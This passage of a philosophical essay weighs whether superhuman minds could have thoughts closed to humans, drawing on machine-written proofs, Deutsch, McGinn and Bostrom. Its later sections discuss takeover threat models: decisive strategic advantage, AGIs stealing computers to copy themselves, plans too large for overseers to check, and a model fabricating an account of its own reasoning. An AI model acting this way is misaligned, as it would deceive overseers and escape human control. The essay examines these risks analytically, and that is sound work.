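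Professional Go players now play positions that their predecessors would have simplified, but they still make more mistakes as the fights accumulate. In games between different programs, the error rate stays low throughout. This difference would fit with people having learned which positions are worth entering but being unable to keep track of everything in them. A limit on how many things a person can relate at once would produce that pattern, but so would a program's greater speed, and neither explanation requires an idea about Go that people cannot form.

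### A proof too long to read

Games are a poor test of whether people can grasp an explanation, because a player can choose the right move without knowing why it is right. A mathematical proof is supposed to give the reasons, but it can be correct even if no one has followed all of it, as mathematicians found with the four-colour theorem.

The theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken at the University of Illinois proved it with the help of a computer. In outline, the proof goes like this:

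1. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with as few regions as possible. Every map with fewer regions then needs at most four.
2. This map must contain at least one arrangement of regions from a certain list.
3. Whichever arrangement it contains, one can replace that part with something simpler to get a smaller map, colour the smaller map with four colours, and use the result to colour the original with four.
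4. So the original map did not need five colours after all, which contradicts the first step.

The list had well over a thousand arrangements, and the computer took more than a thousand hours to check them. Other mathematicians later shortened the list to 633, still far too many to check comfortably by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof that Coq could check from beginning to end. Coq is a proof assistant, a program that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

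A student can understand the outline above and, with enough patience, could check any one of the arrangements. The proof requires no concept that people lack, but they know of no reason why all the arrangements work except that each one does. Even someone who lived long enough to check them all by hand wouldn't learn such a reason. There may be a better proof that supplies one, and a cleverer mind might find it. If there isn't, no mind has an understanding of the theorem that we lack.

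### The machine-written proofs of 2026

In the four-colour proof, people supplied the ideas and the computer worked through the cases. AI systems now supply ideas as well. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least ten years. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that staff helped prepare the manuscripts but the AI system produced the mathematical arguments. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI had also published complete versions of all ten proofs in Lean, a proof assistant like Coq. None of these proofs contained "sorry", which Lean users can write in place of a step they haven't proved. By September, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), Anthropic and Google had also reported advances in AI-driven mathematics.

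On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, in 372 families of related results, from an unreleased model that it had given about 4,000 problems. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science, and an answer to a question about operator algebras from the 1940s. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the independent advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

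Lean had checked only some of these results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a formal version. Human readers have to check the rest, and OpenAI has said that some of them may contain errors. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, as Mint reported in *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

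A Lean check is very strong evidence that a proof is valid, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind. Lean also can't show that a result is new or important. And a check doesn't give anyone an understanding of the proof, since Turing's clerk could do the checking by following rules, without understanding the proof.

It is too early to know how much of this work mathematicians will understand. According to Mint, some have questioned whether the solutions are clear enough for others to follow the reasoning and build on it. That complaint is about the writing, so better writing might resolve it. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 families. It says it will improve how it explains results in future releases, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From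 An Unreleased Model* reports that the company will also pay for workshops on understanding major results. Experts usually take months or years to absorb a major proof by a human, so confusion in the first week would not be evidence of cognitive closure.

### Knowing that a theorem is true and seeing why

One of the October manuscripts concerns the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis says that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only at points whose real part is 1/2. The manuscript contains a claimed proof of a weaker statement, that the function is never zero where the real part is greater than 7/8. Any specialist can understand this statement and could use it in other proofs without reading the manuscript.

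If the proof is correct, people have a truth that they had been unable to reach, but they might still find the argument impossible to take in. In Vlerick and Boudry's terms, they would not be representationally closed to the result, but they might be psychologically closed to the proof. Some physicists similarly use quantum mechanics without finding it intuitive, but physicists worked out that theory themselves. Here a machine would have produced the proof, so the result counts as within human reach only if such machines count as an aid to thinking, as pen and paper do.

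But the distinction is less useful in mathematics than in physics, because mathematicians mostly want proofs for the understanding they provide. An accurate physical theory makes predictions even if nobody understands it, whereas a proof that nobody understands shows little more than that the theorem is true. Mathematicians who understood the proof could adapt its method to another problem, or say which step would fail if they changed an assumption. A workshop could test whether they can do either.

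Formal proofs do rule out one kind of closure. Lean is a language that people designed, and every term in a Lean proof is defined using only earlier ones, down to a small set of basic rules that people wrote. So however a machine finds a Lean proof, the proof can't depend on a concept that nobody could define, as McGinn thinks the theory of consciousness would. Nor can it combine ideas in a way that human language can't express, which is where Hofweber suggested our limits might lie.

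But people can have a definition without seeing the point of it. A machine-written proof might precisely define 300 new objects without showing why anyone would want them. Human mathematicians have the same problem with each other's work, and they solve it by finding better names, simpler cases and useful pictures. That might not always be possible, since the 300 objects could be like the theory with twenty interlocking concepts.

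A mathematician can ask a language model to prove a simpler case or explain the same step five different ways, whereas the grandmasters had only AlphaZero's examples to learn from. If the mathematician still could not follow a proof after years of this, a poor explanation would be a less likely reason. Researchers could check that there was something to learn by adapting the method that Schut and colleagues used. They would give the proof to a second AI system that had not produced it, and test whether that system could then solve new problems of the same kind.

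Suppose it could, but the best mathematicians in the field, after years of work, could still only verify the proof line by line. That would be much better evidence for closure than a rat's failure with prime numbers, but nobody seems to have reported such a case. Deutsch could still say that the mathematicians needed more memory. Someone could test this by giving the second system no more working memory than a person has.

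## What the dispute implies for superhuman minds

Engineers may one day build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do every kind of thinking a person can. Deutsch and McGinn disagree about whether such a machine, or a better successor, could understand things that no human ever will.

In a conversation with Pinker hosted by Walker, Deutsch says that a universal computer can run an AGI, and that no program could be more than an AGI. Faster machines with more memory are possible, but he thinks they would be capable of the same range of thoughts as people. If he is right, Vinge's strong superhumanity, a mind better in kind than ours, is impossible, and only the weak sort, a human-like mind that runs faster, could exist. This conclusion depends on Deutsch's separate claim that there is only one kind of explainer, which the theory of computation doesn't establish.

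If Deutsch is right, people could eventually learn whatever an AGI discovered, though this might be hard even for experts. In an interview on *Strange Loop*, a podcast by the software company Sana, he says he can work through Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, line by line and prove that it works, but has no intuition for why. He would presumably call this a problem he hasn't solved yet.

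McGinn allows for minds that are better than ours in kind, but he wouldn't expect most attempts to improve on human intelligence to produce one. He said of larger frontal lobes that more general intelligence of our sort would not help us understand consciousness. In his view, even a much faster machine would need a different way of forming concepts. Nobody has shown that any existing machine forms concepts differently in McGinn's sense, although AlphaZero did develop chess concepts without studying human games.

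### Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom divides superhuman minds more finely than Vinge did. In chapter 3 of *Superintelligence* (2014), he describes three kinds:

- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. It does best on problems that divide into parts, because its members can work on them at the same time.
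- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, in a way that speed and numbers don't explain.

Bostrom's first argument for the third kind is a comparison with animals. Some whales and elephants have bigger brains than people, and ants live in large, orderly societies, but none of them can reason as people do. So neither brain size nor cooperation fully accounts for our advantage, and another mind might have a similar advantage over us. Deutsch would agree with much of this, since he thinks apes lack the right program. But he would deny that a better program than ours is possible, because he thinks humans have already crossed the only threshold.

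Bostrom's second argument draws on people who lack one particular ability. People with congenital amusia cannot recognise or hum a simple tune, though most are normal in other respects. Some autistic people find it very hard to read social situations but do well at other things. Bostrom concludes that these talents depend on specialised circuits as well as general intelligence. There may therefore be useful talents that no human has, and a mind with no more computing power than ours could have one of them.

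This is a good argument that we lack some talents, but a weaker one that some thoughts are beyond us. Someone with amusia can learn what a melody is, measure the pitches in a recording and work out which tune it is. They would be slow and would miss something about how music sounds, but they could understand a theory of harmony. A mind with a talent we lack might likewise see at a glance what would take us years to work out.

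Better judgment about which ideas to pursue would still be a large advantage. A mathematician who can tell which two of ten moves are promising gets much further than one who is only faster. Bostrom's definition of quality superintelligence doesn't require more than this, so a mind could be vastly smarter than us without having any thought that a person could never follow.

Bostrom also distinguishes what a mind can do directly from its indirect reach, which is what it could do by first building something else. Each kind of superintelligence could in time develop the technology to create the other two, so he concludes that all three have equal indirect reach. He adds that humans belong in the same group if we can eventually create any one of them.

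Bostrom is asking what a mind could get done, while Deutsch's similar-sounding claim that people can match any other mind by adopting its technology is about what people could understand. If people can build a quality superintelligence, then every problem it can solve is within their indirect reach, including any whose solutions no person could follow. McGinn could accept that humans and superintelligences have equal indirect reach and still say that human minds are closed to the theory of consciousness.

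McGinn could accept that people might build a mind that understands consciousness, since people can make a mind without understanding its thoughts. Even with such a machine, they might understand consciousness no better than before.

Deutsch and Bostrom also emphasise different timescales. Deutsch's claim is about what people could eventually understand, while Bostrom points out that any of the three superintelligences could create the others much sooner than we could create the first. If such a mind were hostile, our ability to catch up with it in a few centuries would do little to protect us.

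### Range and power

A mind's range is what it could come to understand, given as much time and memory as it needs. Its power is what it can bring about in a given period. The two can vary separately, which gives four combinations:

| | Power similar to ours | Power far greater than ours |
|---|---|---|
| **Same range as ours** | An AGI on modest hardware, which would be like one more colleague | A human-like mind that runs a million times faster, or a vast number of such minds working together |
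| **Different range** | A mind that understands consciousness but is no better than a person at anything else | A mind that has thoughts closed to us and can also outplan and outbuild us |

Deutsch's view rules out any mind that can think a wider range of thoughts than ours. McGinn's view allows all four combinations, including a mind with a wider range than ours but no other advantage. That combination fits his theory surprisingly well, because he thinks the missing theory of consciousness may be simple, so a mind could grasp it without being exceptional in any other way.

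The post *why i no longer find rationalist ai safety arguments*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on Deutsch's idea of universal explainers. It denies that language models will become superintelligent if companies keep making them larger, and it describes a true AGI as a person. Someone might go on from there to argue as follows:

1. No mind can understand anything that humans could never understand.
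2. So no machine could be qualitatively superior to us.
3. So an AGI would be no more dangerous than another human being.

The third step doesn't follow, because the first is about range and the danger depends mostly on power. Vinge's prisoner thinks the same way as his captors but a million times faster, and he escapes. Likewise, an army with aircraft can defeat an army with spears, even though the soldiers on both sides could understand the same things.

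A machine with a narrower range than ours could be powerful too. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asked about a program trained on financial history and told to make a trillion dollars on the stock market. Deutsch doubted that this would work as well in the economy as it does in chess, because most economic value comes from new knowledge, such as the idea that people would want smartphones, which only a person or an AGI could have. He said that if a program did make a fortune from obscure trades, the valuable thing would be its inventor's idea of how to search for them. He may be right that the inventor deserves the credit, but the program would still have made its owner a fortune.

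Greater range could make a powerful mind harder to control, because nobody could check a plan that relied on concepts people cannot form. But people might also be unable to check the plans of a mind with the same range as ours, because there was too much to read. By Bostrom's figures, a mind running a million times faster than ours would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. If reading the results took a tenth as long as producing them, a hundred people would need a year to read that day's output, so they would never catch up, even though they could understand any page of it.

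### Whether speed and copies would be enough

Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let whoever has it take complete control of the world. People who disagree with Deutsch about the danger of AGI can argue that speed, memory and copying might be enough for such a lead, even if an AGI had no thoughts that humans couldn't have. A thousand copies of a mind, each running a thousand times faster than a person, would do a million years of thinking in a year.

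Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind suggests something similar in an essay about what might follow AGI, summarised in the Russian-language article *Что будет после AGI* (2026). He thinks that making AGIs faster and more numerous might be enough to produce some forms of superintelligence, though it would not guarantee every ability needed. If present trends continue, the computing for an intellectual task might cost a thousand dollars in ten years, compared with a billion now. Genewein defines a superintelligence only as a system that consistently outperforms large teams of specialists at work that takes people years. Thoughts beyond human reach aren't part of this definition, and he isn't replying to Deutsch. He also expects large groups of AGIs to lose some efficiency in coordinating, and says that errors could spread among them.

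Deutsch expects less from speed and copies, for several reasons. He told Pinker that runaway self-improvement is among the least plausible parts of the doom scenario, because a machine would have to do experiments to get better hardware. On *Strange Loop* he gives the example of an astronomer who must wait three years for satellite data, however fast she thinks. But a pure mathematician who thought ten times as fast would get ten times as much thinking done.

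The effect is easy to calculate. If a fraction *w* of a project is waiting that nobody can shorten, and thinking speeds up by a factor *s*, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*).

If a ten-year project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments, a mind a million times faster would finish the thinking in about five minutes, but the project would still take a year. That is only a tenfold speedup, which is a serious objection to the idea of an overnight explosion. Still, a rival who finished every such project in a tenth of the time would be hard to compete with. The calculation also assumes that the faster mind runs the same experiments, but it might learn as much from fewer.

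Deutsch's second reason is that people can have fast computers too. He sees no difference in principle between a very fast AGI and a person with a fast computer. In practice the difference could be large. He estimates that language models let him write perhaps twice as fast, which is nowhere near a factor of ten thousand. An AGI could speed up all its thinking by moving to a better machine. A person with the same machine would still have to read its output at human speed, unless somebody worked out how to connect it to the brain. If that took fifty years, the AGI would have a fifty-year lead.

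Joel Hellermark, one of the podcast's hosts, also asked whether a billion minds as good as Deutsch's would be a huge advantage for humanity. Deutsch said that two might be, but that a billion copies would all want the same perfect job. He takes the economic principle of comparative advantage to imply that people are valuable because they differ. His other host, Gustav Söderström, suggested that two Deutsches working at once should achieve more than one. Deutsch replied that they would be doing the same thing, and that a second lifetime after the first would be more useful.

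This seems to conflict with what he told Pinker about twins. He said that two people with the same genes and surroundings can turn out differently because each creates new ideas, and recalled William Godwin's remark that two boys walking through a forest together have different experiences. If that is true of twins, two copies of an AGI should begin to differ as soon as they start on different problems. They could also agree in advance to divide the work. Copies worth little on the job market could still be dangerous, since an army doesn't need each soldier to have a unique talent.

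He also thinks that AGIs would rarely copy themselves, because each would own the computer it ran on. A copy would need another computer, whose owner would have to give it up, as a donor gives up a kidney. This describes how a decent society might treat AGIs, but it wouldn't stop an AGI willing to steal computers from copying itself.

### A person who could be an enemy

Deutsch thinks that AGIs would be people, and he expects them to pose the kind of danger that people pose. In his talk *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, he said that trying to shackle an AGI's thinking would be slavery. He told Pinker that the most plausible AGI disaster would be a slave revolt, though he guesses that we won't make the mistake of enslaving AGIs.

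Pinker asked why a machine should mind being a slave. Following Hume, he thinks a system's intelligence doesn't determine what it wants, so an AI could look for a cure or compose a melody without craving freedom, unless someone had programmed it to. Deutsch replied that a creative machine cannot also be obedient. In his example of generating electricity in 1900, a creative machine would have to choose between pursuing steam, chemistry and sunlight, and would need its own values to do so. If it couldn't revise those values, he argued, it would eventually reach a dead end.

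Deutsch may be right that a creative mind must be able to change its values, but that ability makes neither a revolt nor good behaviour likely. A scientist can change her mind about which problems matter and still want to please her employer. A mind that can revise its values could also revise them for the worse. Deutsch admits on *Strange Loop* that there is no upper limit to the size of the errors general-purpose explainers can make, and he thinks that creative societies have destroyed themselves many times.

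His remedy is to bring AGIs up as members of society. He credits the Enlightenment with what Popper called traditions of criticism, which let people challenge almost anything without destroying society. He told Pinker that it would be a crime to create an AGI without giving it the means to join us, and that we should change our laws, including education laws, before we make one. He thinks we are already very good at raising people, since at most one child in 100 million or so grows up to be a serious danger to society.

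That figure is only a rough guess, but even if it is right, a world of eight billion would have about eighty such people. The rest of us can usually contain them because each has one body and thinks at about the same speed as we do. An AGI with the same chance of turning out badly could have far more power, and if it copied itself, the copies would start out with its bad intentions. Children also have feelings, shaped by evolution, that parents can appeal to, and an AGI might not. So Deutsch's comparison with children is a reason to treat AGIs decently, but much weaker evidence that decent treatment would be enough.

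Pinker would rather build AIs as tools, and he doubts that we could ever tell whether one had feelings. Deutsch thinks every AGI would have feelings, because he regards subjective experience as part of general intelligence. McGinn's view makes the question harder than either suggests. If people cannot understand how brains produce consciousness, engineers could create a new kind of person, or an unfeeling imitation of one, and have no theory for determining which they had made.

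### Altman's question about quantum gravity

On 24 September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was at the publisher Axel Springer's headquarters in Berlin to collect an award. According to Telecom Live's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*, his host, Mathias Döpfner, asked him about his favourite book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, then surprised him by bringing in Deutsch live from Oxford.

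Physicists have been trying for about a century to fit gravity into quantum theory. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* quotes Altman asking Deutsch to imagine that a future model called GPT-8 succeeded and could tell the story of how it did it, including what problems it had been thinking about and why it chose this one. Its output would still look like a language model's. Altman asked whether that would convince him. "I think it would, yes," Deutsch answered, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

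The Spectator Australia quotes Deutsch as saying that large language models are not the way to achieve AGI, and Digital Trends' *the father of quantum computing believes AGI will be a person* reports that he calls current systems "obedient optimizers". When Hellermark asked him on *Strange Loop* what would be a sign of progress towards AGI, Deutsch said it would be a book or paper explaining what general intelligence is and why a certain kind of program would have it, rather than anything in a machine. Yet he told Altman that a machine's achievement, together with its story, could persuade him without any such theory.

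Deutsch's two answers are compatible if he thinks a theory would be the best evidence but a good enough story would suffice. People recognised each other as intelligent long before anyone studied the brain. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reproduces a comment in which he says that we know people are general intelligences by telling their story, and that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations". A program that solved quantum gravity because somebody typed in the problem would be weaker evidence of general intelligence than one that noticed the problem and had a reason to care about it.

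Windows Central objects that a model could solve quantum gravity without being good at much else. On Deutsch's view this wouldn't matter, because any mind that can really explain one thing could learn to explain the rest. The objection matters more to those who think some minds can explain only some things.

A more serious difficulty with the story is that a language model could solve the problem in one way and then write a convincing account of something else, drawing on the many memoirs by physicists in its training data. People also misremember why they did things, so the account wouldn't have to be perfect. But researchers could compare the account with a record of the guesses the model had tried and abandoned. They could also let the model choose its next problem and see whether the reasons it had given for choosing the first predicted what it did.

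The machine-written mathematics of 2026 would not pass this test, even if every proof is correct. OpenAI gave its model the problems, so people had largely chosen what it would work on. Deutsch doesn't seem to have commented publicly on those results. If a later model chose its own problems and explained them well enough to satisfy him, he would have to regard it as a person and say that a company running it day and night to answer customers' questions was enslaving it.
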